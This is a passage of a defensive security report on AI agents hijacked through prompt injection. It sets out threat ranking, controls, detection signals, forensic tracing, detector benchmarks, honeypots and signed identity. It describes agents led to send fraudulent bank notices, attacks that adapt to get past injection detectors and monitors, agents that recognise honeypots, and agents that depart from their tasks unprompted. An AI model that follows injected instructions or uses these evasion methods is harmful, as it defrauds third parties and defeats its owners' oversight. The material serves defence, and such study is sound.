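6. **Rank the resulting harms.** ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Because step 5 takes the hijack for granted, the ranking depends mainly on how many parties would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

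For the support agent, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | What the attacker does | Who suffers | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emails a notice of changed bank details | 40 partners, and anyone else the agent can email | Rarely, once the victim has paid |
| 2 | Redirects deliveries to another address | 40 partners | Only before the goods leave |
| 3 | Copies orders and prices | 40 partners | No |
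| 4 | Runs up a large bill for the model | The manufacturer | Sometimes, if the provider gives a refund |

The order is a matter of judgement. A partner whose prices are its most valuable secret might put the third harm first.

The owner needs to repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, or another agent starts to rely on it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust that agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

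### What a model of the owner's own losses misses

If the manufacturer considered only its own losses, it would probably rank the support agent low. Suppose a hijacked support agent would cost it $5,000 in staff time and a hijacked payroll agent would cost it $50,000. The manufacturer would protect the payroll agent first. But if an attacker could defraud each of its 40 partners of $20,000 through the support agent, the partners would lose $800,000, and the support agent would come first.

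The mistake is easiest to make with an agent that holds none of the owner's secrets. It looks harmless, so the owner may connect it to a public mailbox. The partners can't correct the mistake because they don't know what the agent's token allows.

The manufacturer's estimate includes its partners' losses only if defrauded partners would trace the fraud back to the agent, then sue or take their business elsewhere. Each partner sees one plausible email or one changed order, and may blame its own staff. Some companies at risk from the Salesloft Drift thefts had never heard of Drift, so they had little chance of tracing an attack to it.

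### Reducing the number of exposed partners

With the original token, an attacker who hijacks the support agent can reach all 40 partners at once. The manufacturer could instead give the agent a new token for each task, which covers one partner and expires when the task ends. If the agent handles six tasks an hour and the manufacturer takes two hours to detect the hijack and stop the agent, the attacker can reach at most 12 partners:

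E = min(N, r × t) = min(40, 6 × 2) = 12

Here E is the number of partners exposed, N is the total number of partners, r is tasks per hour, and t is the number of hours until the agent can no longer get new tokens. The attacker cannot expose more partners than there are, so E is the smaller of N and r × t.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each task involves a different partner. This is the worst case, and in practice some partners would write more than once.
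- Software outside the agent issues the tokens and enforces the limit of six tasks an hour. Without the limit, an attacker could send the agent 20 emails an hour and reach all 40 partners in two hours.
- The manufacturer has revoked the old token, and the agent can't find another credential with broad access.
- The agent can email only the partner whose task it is handling. If it can still write to anyone, the attacker can send all 40 partners the false bank details without using a token at all.
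- The attacker keeps control of the agent from one task to the next.
- Access to one partner's purchasing system does not lead to another's.

The table compares possible changes under these assumptions, except where a row says otherwise.

| Change | Partners exposed before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| None: one token for all partners, detection after two hours | 40 |
| Same token, detection after one hour | 40 |
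| Same token, limit of six tasks an hour | 40 |
| One-partner tokens, no limit on tasks | Up to 40 |
| One-partner tokens, six tasks an hour | 12 |
| One-partner tokens, six tasks an hour, detection after one hour | 6 |
| One-partner tokens, three tasks an hour, detection after two hours | 6 |

Replacing the token helps most, because until the manufacturer replaces it, neither a task limit nor faster detection reduces the number. After that, halving the detection time has the same effect as halving the number of tasks. Faster detection is usually the better choice, because it does not keep partners waiting for an answer.

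The advantage of one-partner tokens runs out after 6 hours and 40 minutes, when the agent has handled 40 tasks. If the agent works overnight and nobody checks it until morning, the attacker could still reach every partner. The manufacturer could lower the limit at night or issue no tokens until staff arrive.

A partner's exposure also doesn't depend much on how long the task lasts. The attacker in the Salesloft Drift campaign copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so even a ten-minute token gives an attacker time to do serious damage to the partner it covers.

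### What each control stops, what it costs and how it fails

**Narrow, short-lived credentials** limit what an attacker can do with the agent and how long a stolen token remains useful. Several existing standards support them. NIST names Rich Authorization Requests, which let an application request permission for one specific action, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a secret key so that a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP would not stop an attacker who also steals the key or who directs the agent that holds it.

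The main drawback is the work of setting up a token issuer and getting the receiving services to accept narrow tokens. The manufacturer cannot use one-partner tokens unless the ordering network supports them. The issuer is also a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can create a token for any partner. The issuer should choose the partner from the sender's verified account, not from a name in the message, because an attacker can write the message. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that a system should check permissions at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit a permission the agent should no longer have.

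An **egress allow-list** restricts the outside addresses an agent can contact. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends a strict list where possible, with a monitored gateway for any traffic the agent needs. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use the new term, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

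The support agent needs to contact only the mail server and the ordering network, so its list of allowed destinations would be short and easy to maintain. The list would stop the agent from downloading malware from an attacker's website or sending its token there. The agent could still attack the partners, whose systems are on the ordering network, and receive an attacker's instructions by email.

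An allow-list can also fail when an allowed site carries the attacker's commands. In the ZombAI demonstration, ChatGPT fetched its orders from discussion threads on GitHub, which a coding agent usually needs to reach. SesameOp's commands were in an OpenAI account. Allowing a whole site lets the agent reach every account on it, including the attacker's. The owner can allow only particular accounts or pages, or let the agent read but not post, but this requires a gateway that can inspect encrypted traffic and someone to maintain the rules. A research agent that visits hundreds of new sites a day can hardly use an allow-list.

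A **sandbox** isolates an agent so that any malware it runs can't reach the rest of the machine. NIST suggests sandboxes for agents on employees' own computers, because these agents often run under the employee's account and can do whatever the employee can. A sandbox can also discard changes to the agent's own files, which is how one stopped AgentWorm. However, the owner has to pass in every file and tool the agent needs, and useful work is also lost unless the owner saves it elsewhere.

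Running the support agent in a sandbox would not protect the partners, because the agent can change an order or send an email without running commands. It uses connections that the owner deliberately left open. A sandbox also fails if the attacker can switch it off, as the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253 allowed.

**Write-protected startup files** stop an attacker from adding instructions that the agent will load in every later session. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a related measure, a cryptographic check that the agent's task definitions and constraints have not changed. The protection has to be set from an account the agent cannot use, or the agent may be able to remove it. The owner should also read the files before locking them, since the lock will preserve anything an attacker has already added. Locking the files also prevents the agent from updating its own instructions, so an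 administrator has to make even small changes.

Locked files work well with tokens that each give access to only one partner. If each task starts a fresh session and the attacker cannot leave instructions behind, one malicious email exposes one partner instead of up to 12. The attacker can still send more emails, or rely on a later search to retrieve the instructions from a stored email or document.

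The owner can also **separate reading from acting**. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest clearly separated roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the manufacturer, a reader with no token could read each email and fill in a form with the order number, one of five permitted requests and, if necessary, a new address. A second component would hold the token and receive only the form. If an email contained an instruction to copy every partner's prices, the reader could not pass it on, because the form has no such option.

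The separation fails if the form has a free-text field, such as one for an address. An attacker could put instructions there, and a language model serving as the second component might follow them, as the models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested did. Ordinary software should therefore check that the address is real before passing it on. Even a perfect form does not stop someone from impersonating a partner and asking for a delivery to the wrong address. Separation also makes the system less flexible, because requests that do not fit the form have to go to a person.

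**Rate limits** restrict how much an attacker can do before detection. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend them to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. An owner worried about a hijacked agent reaching outsiders should limit how many different outsiders it can contact in an hour, as well as how many messages it can send, because one message to each of 12 partners has very different consequences from 12 messages to one partner. Limiting contacts causes delays when many partners have a genuine problem on the same day.

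An attacker who can edit the agent's settings can raise any limit set there, and one who has copied the token can avoid the limit by using the token from another machine. Enforcing the limit in the ordering network is safer, but even there it does little against a patient attacker or one who wants to reach a single valuable partner.

**Human approval for outward actions** can stop a harmful message or change even when every other control has failed. But if the support agent handles six tasks an hour for eight hours and each needs a two-minute approval, someone spends 96 minutes a day on approvals. NIST also warns that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow", and compares this to attacks in which criminals send a user so many login prompts that the user eventually approves one.

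An approval gives little protection if the approver sees only the agent's summary of the action, because a hijacked agent can write a false one. The approval screen should show the exact recipient and text, taken directly from the pending action. ASD's ACSC and its partners also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance, as a way to reduce the number of approval requests. The manufacturer could let routine address corrections through and require approval for anything unusual. It could also remove abilities the agent does not need. The support agent has no reason to write about payments, so the manufacturer could limit its replies to a few standard texts about deliveries. The attacker could not then use it to send a notice of changed bank details,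 and nobody would have to approve the replies.

For the support agent, the manufacturer should start with tokens limited to one partner, the task limit and restricted replies, since these directly reduce what an attacker can do to the partners. A sandbox and an allow-list are more urgent for a coding agent, which routinely runs commands and downloads software.

### What official guidance recommends

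The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers all the controls above in some form. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to increase their access gradually. CISA has since repeated part of this advice. Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency urged tighter access controls in early December 2026, after AI-driven intrusions across government and critical infrastructure.

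OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks for agentic applications includes goal hijack, supply-chain vulnerabilities, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The security company Aikido describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege, the older rule that a program should have only the access it needs. A support agent with a narrowly scoped token may satisfy least privilege but still violate least agency if it can send replies without review and doesn't need to.

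NIST's work on agents is spread over several projects, many of them unfinished:

| Work | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity | Under way |
| Agent identity project | How existing identity standards can apply to agents | Concept paper published in February 2026 |
| Token guidelines | Protecting access tokens from theft and misuse | Final since September 2026 |
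| Key practices, with NSA and CISA | Incidents in which agents exceed their instructions | Version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary |
| Attack taxonomy | Attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 |
| Control overlays | Security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents | Agent overlays proposed as of October 2026 |

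ExecutiveGov summarizes the three priorities of the standards initiative, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out the identity project. An owner who wants detailed NIST controls for an agent today has to adapt general ones. The token guidelines NIST announced in September (NIST, 2026) are the most directly useful for an agent like the manufacturer's.

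The agencies and OWASP agree that an owner should limit an agent's access and freedom to what its task requires. The government bodies also agree that an owner should not rely on the model to behave well. NIST says model safeguards alone cannot yet meet the security challenges agents create, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

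NIST and ASD's ACSC, with its partners, put different weight on human approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners list network egress among the actions that may need approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. Read literally, this would cover every reply sent by an agent that answers mail, which would produce the constant requests that NIST warns about. An owner can follow both by requiring approval only for the outward actions that rank highest in the threat model.

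### Where the guidance leaves out harm to outsiders

All five scenarios in the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners take place inside the organisation that runs the agents. Customers could be harmed in some of them, such as one in which an attacker moves from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds, but none describes an attack spreading to another organisation. The guidance mentions "downstream use" in its scope, and an appendix advises developers to understand a component's possible external effects before including it. However, the guidance does not call for the owner to count the outsiders an agent could harm or to rank those harms.

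This omission affects how an owner applies the rest of the advice. The manufacturer would probably describe its support agent as a low-risk system doing a non-sensitive task, and conclude that it meets the agencies' condition. The 40 partners would disagree if they knew what the agent's token allowed. The condition works only if the owner includes the partners' losses when judging whether an agent is low-risk.

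NIST says its planned overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". A partner's accountant who receives a false notice from the support agent is not a user in the ordinary sense, but NIST has not finished the overlays for agents and they could still cover such people. OWASP's list sorts risks by how an attack works rather than by who is harmed, so an owner can use it to find routes into an agent but needs a separate list of the people an attack could harm.

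NIST, NSA and CISA pay more attention to outsiders. They tell organisations to set up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and one of their ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. However, their guidance concerns agents that take significant actions without instructions from their operator or an attacker. In a footnote, the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of such an incident. The guidance is also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say it may apply to those that deploy them. The manufacturer could still set up a reporting channel at little cost by giving its 40 partners a phone number to call when a message from the support agent looks wrong. A call from the first partner to notice a problem might also shorten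 the two hours the manufacturer needs to detect a hijack.

### How widely owners use these controls

From the available figures, many owners appear not to have adopted even basic controls. None of the 82 OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues read turned on the sandbox. In the survey that Sophos cites, only 16% of enterprises governed their agents' access effectively, though that figure depends heavily on the survey's definition of "effectively".

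Neither figure measures how many owners use one-partner tokens, egress allow-lists or approval for outgoing messages. NIST gives no percentage either, but it reports, based on public comments and discussions with people who build and use agents, that giving agents a person's own login details has quickly become common and that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. A supplier or business partner may therefore be running an agent with far more access than its task requires, so it is worth asking what their agents' credentials allow.

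## Detecting a hijacked agent

Once each of the support agent's tokens covers only one partner, the number of partners an attacker can reach depends on how quickly someone notices the hijack. Noticing it can take a long time, because several organisations each hold part of the evidence and most of it looks like ordinary work.

### Six places to look

| Where | What it shows | What it misses | Who holds the data |
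|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's record of prompts and tool calls | What the model read, what it did next and what came back | Use of a stolen token from another machine, and anything malware does outside the agent's tools | The owner, or the supplier that hosts the agent |
| The host machine | Changed files, new programs and scheduled tasks | Why the agent acted, and attacks that use only its normal tools | Whoever runs the machine |
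| Egress | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Usually the contents, and attacks through a service the agent is meant to use | The owner's network team or cloud company |
| Login and token records | Which credential did what, and from which address | Whether the owner wanted the action | The connected service, which may share them with the owner |
| The AI provider | Prompts and answers, and similar activity in other customers' accounts | What the tools did afterwards, unless the results return to the model | The provider |
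| The downstream victim | The message or change that arrived, and the damage | What caused it | The victim |

The Salesloft Drift thefts left traces in Salesforce's logs but not in the agent's conversations. In TrendAI's support-ticket attack, the agent itself used its usual credential from its usual machine, so the login records would look normal, and only the agent's own record would connect the posted secrets to the ticket. An owner who kept only one of these records would miss one of the two attacks.

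Comparing the agent's record of its tool calls with a mail server's log can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose a partner forwards a suspicious email, and the server's log shows that it was sent from the manufacturer's account. If the agent's record contains a matching tool call, the next step is to find out what the agent had been reading. If it doesn't, someone may have used the account's credential without going through the agent, or the agent's record may be incomplete.

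The agent's record is the most useful starting point because it contains both the text the agent read and the actions it took. An attacker who can run commands on the agent's machine may be able to alter the record, so the owner should send a copy to storage that the agent cannot change. The copy should leave out passwords and keys. If a supplier hosts the agent, the owner needs to agree with the supplier in advance on which records it will hand over and how quickly.

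AI providers can notice the same attack in many accounts, but attackers can limit what any one provider sees. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite an experiment in which two models shared the work of writing malicious code. They succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when either model worked alone. Each provider would have seen only its own model's part.

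### Five signals and their innocent causes

The most general signal is **an action that no user request explains**. Attackers usually hijack an agent to do something its user did not ask for, but agents also stray from their tasks without an attacker. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 logs without injections and found that 25 of the 394 steps it could assess departed from the user's request. Harmless text can also prompt extra actions, such as when a colleague's email asks for a document. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that real tool outputs are full of text asking for things the user did not request. An unexplained action is more worrying if it reaches an outsider or uses a tool the agent's job does not require.

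**A changed startup file** may mean that an attacker has lasting control, but upgrades and administrators also change these files, and some agents update their own instructions by design. The owner can compare the file with the last approved copy, then check which program changed it and what the agent had read just before. If the file is write-protected and no administrator made the change, an intrusion is the likely explanation.

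An agent that **regularly fetches outside text and then acts** may be collecting instructions from an attacker. Mail agents and price monitors also fetch text on a schedule, so the action matters more than the timing. For example, a price monitor might normally read a page every hour and update a spreadsheet. If it searches the user's mailbox after reading the page, someone should find out why. Egress records show only the fetch, so the owner needs a record of the agent's actions to see what followed.

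**A first-time destination** is a strong signal for the support agent, which needs to contact only two destinations, but almost useless for a research agent. Cloud services also change their internet addresses, which can make a familiar service look new. For an agent that sends mail, each new recipient also counts as a first-time destination, but a growing company writes to new customers every week. This signal would have missed the false notice of changed bank details because it went to a long-standing customer.

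**A token used from a new place** suggests theft, because most agents run from a few known machines. Innocent causes include a move to another data centre, a backup server taking over and an administrator testing the connection from home. The owner can rule out most of these by keeping a list of the addresses each agent uses. The signal does not appear if the attacker directs the agent itself, because the requests then come from the usual machine.

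### Linking a tool call to the text that prompted it

When a customer reports a false notice of changed bank details, the manufacturer can work backwards from the message:

1. Find the tool call that sent the message, using the recipient and the time.
2. Go back to the start of the task. For a chat agent, this is the user's latest request. The mail agent works without one, so its standing task and the incoming email that started the session take its place.
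3. List everything the agent read and did in between.
4. Mark the calls that the task does not explain. Answering a routine enquiry does not require a search for the company's regular correspondents or a message to one of them.
5. Follow the marked calls back to the first piece of outside text that led to them. Here it is the attacker's enquiry, which the agent read just before it searched for correspondents.

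The last step is the hardest because the agent may have been doing legitimate work at the same time, so the call just before a suspicious one may be unrelated to it. AgentTracer, built by Yao and colleagues, therefore uses the reasoning that many agents write down before each call to work out which earlier results influenced which later actions. It then checks each action against what the user authorised, including the action's target and any limits the user set. If AgentTracer traces the unexplained actions back to outside material, it attributes them to an injection. Otherwise, it leaves open the possibility that the agent misunderstood its task.

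AgentTracer needs the user's request, the written reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. The other fields in this table help with cases that it does not fully cover:

| Log field | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Session number and exact times | Which events belong together, and their order |
| User's request or standing task, word for word | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Each text the model read, with its source and a stored copy | Where an instruction came from, even if the attacker has since deleted the page |
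| Reasoning written before each call, if available | Which text the agent appeared to be acting on |
| Tool name, full arguments, result, and whether the call succeeded | What the agent did |
| An identifier for the credential, but not the credential itself | Which entries in the connected service's log match the call |
| Startup files and memory entries loaded, with the session that last changed each | Whether the instruction arrived in an earlier session |

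Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 600 successful attacks mixed with five months of ordinary logs, which contained 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94% of cases, it identified the log line where the hostile text entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the right line in 94, while Codex and OpenClaw, asked to investigate the logs directly, found it in 70 and 69. When the researchers replaced the links drawn from the agent's reasoning with a simple sequence of events, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%. The tool is therefore likely to be less reliable for agents that do not record their reasoning.

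Someone has to give the tool a suspicious action to start from, so it can help investigate an attack but not raise the first alarm. It also relies on logs that the attacker has not altered, and it cannot trace malicious code that acts outside the agent's tools. Yao and colleagues tested it on 45 attacks in which the hostile text came from an earlier session, and it found the source in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

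A model's written reasoning may be a poor account of why it acted. An investigator can test the explanation by rerunning the task in an isolated environment, several times with the suspect text and several times without it, because results vary from run to run.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack 5 of them. A detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal ones. The company then adds a second, independent signal that catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions, and it investigates only the sessions that both flag.

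| | Hijacked sessions | Normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 5 | 99,995 |
| Flagged by the first detector | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | 99,995 × 0.005 ≈ 500 |
| Flagged by both | 4.75 × 0.90 ≈ 4.3 | 500 × 0.01 = 5 |

With the first detector alone, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time analysts. With both signals, nearly half the alarms are real and checking them all takes about an hour and a half a day, but the company misses roughly one more hijack every two days.

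The calculation works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first does not make one from the second more likely. In practice, the same innocent event often sets off both. When the mail agent handles a new customer, the first detector may react to the unfamiliar request and the second to the new destination. If the second detector flagged 20% of the first's false alarms instead of 1%, the company would have 100 false alarms a day instead of 5.

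The company can measure this overlap by running both detectors on ordinary sessions for a few weeks. Finding out whether they miss the same attacks is harder, because real hijacks are rare and test attacks may not resemble them. A careful attacker who uses only familiar tools and destinations may evade both detectors.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that work by different mechanisms, since a single attack then has to defeat all of them. Two classifiers that check the same text for suspicious wording are a poor pair, especially if they were trained on similar examples. A better pair might be a check of the agent's actions against its task and the ordering network's record of where each token was used. Because these use different evidence, an attacker who can alter one record may not be able to reach the other.

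AI can also help check alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an exercise in which an AI assistant halved the number of alerts people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But an assistant that reads the same emails as the hijacked agent can be misled by the same hidden instructions, so its verdict is not fully independent either.

### How published detectors perform

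Published results often look better than the example above because researchers test detectors on sets with a far higher share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of them included a check of how the results would change if attacks were rarer.

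They then ran their own tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One simple detector scored 0.879 on AgentDrift, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

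Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. One that scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo had mostly learned to recognise five fixed phrases that the benchmark's attacks use. New tools also caused errors. When the researchers hid all tool names from a detector that relied on them, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. An owner should therefore test a detector on the company's own sessions, and again after giving the agent new tools.

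AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, held up better on unfamiliar data. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and uses the model to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions with two models, without the rest of Meta's security package. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested simpler, general rules triggered by types of action such as sending mail or moving money.

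In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) put traps among the agent's tools. They added three fake tools that no legitimate task would need and five fake credentials, and they checked bank accounts, email domains and web addresses against approved lists.

The last column of this table applies each measured false-alarm rate to the 100,000 daily sessions in the example:

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Normal sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day |
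|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 17,300 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 3,800 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 31,300 |
| General rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | 29,300 |
| AgentShield with GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 90.7% | 0 of 485 runs | 0 to 790 |

AgentDrift includes normal sessions designed to look suspicious, which partly explains its higher rate. The general rules did worst where legitimate work resembles an attack. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of normal runs.

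AgentShield's result looks much better than the others, but 485 runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare at this scale. The true rate could be as high as 0.79%, or 790 false alarms a day. Its detection figures are also hard to reconcile. Rassul and Rashid report 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in their main test, all detected, but none in 512 runs of the same model without a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, the approved lists accounted for most detections, and these lists depend on the owner knowing who is legitimate. A list of approved recipients would also let through the false notice to the manufacturer's customer.

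Some detectors read incoming text for injections instead of watching what the agent does. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that their false-alarm rates on tool outputs ranged from 0% to more than 90%. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary documents therefore doesn't predict how a detector will behave inside an agent.

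### Attackers who adapt

A detector that catches known attacks may fail once an attacker starts working around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They ran automated searches that revised an attack after each failure, and they held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the adapted attacks.

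Four of the 12 were detectors that scan text for injections. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, so a detector could not block them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text.

MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user. Attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

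These tests were demanding because the search against the text detectors had access to each detector's confidence score after every attempt, whereas someone emailing the manufacturer might learn only whether the agent replied. However, an attacker who knows which detector the company uses may be able to download a copy and practise on it.

AgentShield did better against attackers who knew about its traps. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks that assumed this knowledge and ran them in three languages. All 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini set off an alarm, and none succeeded against GPT-5-mini. On two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. In some cases the model added spaces to a bank account number, so it no longer matched the entry on the list, and in others it put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield did not check. Rassul and Rashid wrote the attacks in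 advance and did not revise them after each failure, so this was a weaker test than the searches by Nasr and colleagues.

*PIShield* (2025), a detector that reads a model's internal features, reportedly missed few of the attacks that its developers optimised to evade it. The developers suggest that hiding an injection may conflict with making it effective. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give.

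Few detectors that watch an agent's actions have been tested against adaptive attackers. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one such published test for a monitor that enforces written policies. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attacks, but the test used a single attack template. Among the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, only the one for the system Praetor included adaptive attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar gap in research on agents that browse the web.

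Abbasi and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers either, but they found that several detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the hostile text reduced one detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have worked on the agent.

### Decoys and honeypots

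Honeypots have revealed attack tools that used borrowed model servers, and researchers now build detailed imitations of these servers, such as *OllamaDrama* (2026). An owner can also place decoys inside the organisation to catch a hijacked agent. A fake customer database or an unused password has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. Such decoys avoid much of the false-alarm problem, because false alarms no longer increase with the number of normal sessions.

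The manufacturer could place a fake file of bank details where the support agent has no reason to look. If the agent opened it, the company would know that the agent had gone beyond its job, but not why. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list three possible explanations: an outside attacker, an employee who has changed the agent's instructions, or an agent that has strayed by itself. The agent's record is the best place to look for the cause.

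A decoy catches only attackers who touch it. In AgentShield's standard tests, the fake credentials never set off an alarm because the agents did not browse the files where such credentials would be. An attacker who uses the mail agent only to email its usual customers would not touch a decoy either. Decoys also need to be isolated from real systems, or an attacker could use them to reach those systems.

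Researchers use honeypots on the public internet to estimate how often AI agents take part in attacks. Palisade Research, a non-profit, set up an early one in 2024, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025). The decoy server contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a simple program would ignore. It also timed replies to tell agents from people, since the researchers' own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type.

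In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible AI agents. One of the eight followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may have been a person. By early 2026, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, only three of which passed both tests. That is too few agents to show how common AI attackers are, and the honeypot covered only a narrow part of the internet. It also could not show whether an agent belonged to the attacker or had been hijacked from someone else.

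Newer honeypots try to identify the software behind a visit. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that give visitors fake credentials only after they do something revealing, such as writing a short explanation of a change. Models write these texts in recognisably different ways, and the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, in 92% of runs, although that test included only four harnesses. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model. A result such as "OpenClaw with a DeepSeek model" could help an owner search for similar agents in the company, but thousands of people may run the same combination.

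Attackers are also learning to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied attacking agents that skip machines they suspect of being decoys. Fake credentials are harder to recognise, because an attacker usually has to try one to find out whether it is real, and trying it raises the alarm.

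### What a signed identity proves

A site or partner that receives a request from an agent often cannot tell whose agent it is. Signed identity is meant to solve this. The agent's operator keeps a secret key, which its software uses to sign each request. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody changed the signed parts on the way.

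Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a fuller system of agent identifiers, starting with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks. Each agent would have a lasting identifier and information about who runs it and what it may do. A registry would record whether the identifier is still valid. In their hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then asks for the patient's past insurance records, which its declared permissions do not cover. The insurer blocks the request and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent.

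The agent's identity was valid throughout. Prompt injection changes the model's requests, but the software around the model still has the key and signs them. The signature shows which agent sent a request and who is responsible for it, but not whether the owner wanted it. The insurer noticed the hijack only because the agent's request fell outside its declared permissions. If the attacker had used the agent to submit a false claim, which was within its permissions, the request would have passed the identity check.

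A stronger check, called attestation, can show that an agent is running approved software. Cloud companies can already do this in some controlled settings. But an agent running approved software can still follow instructions from a hostile email, because its behaviour depends on what it reads. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that continuous checks of a running agent are further from practical use.

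Signed identity still helps with detection because a receiver can learn what each agent normally does and notice when it does something else. If several organisations see the same identifier in suspicious requests, they can compare records, and the registry can warn others that the agent may be compromised. Once most legitimate agents have valid signatures, a missing or invalid one is also a reason for suspicion.

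That will take time, because developers are working on dozens of incompatible systems. Some existing systems, such as Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identify the organisation behind a request but not the individual agent. An agent using an ordinary web browser can look just like a person and has no standard way to identify itself. Attackers may also steal keys or keep changing identities.

A signature would help the manufacturer's partners reject messages from impostors, but it could also make a fraudulent message from the real agent more convincing. A partner that receives a signed notice of changed bank details should still call the manufacturer, on a number it already has, before paying.

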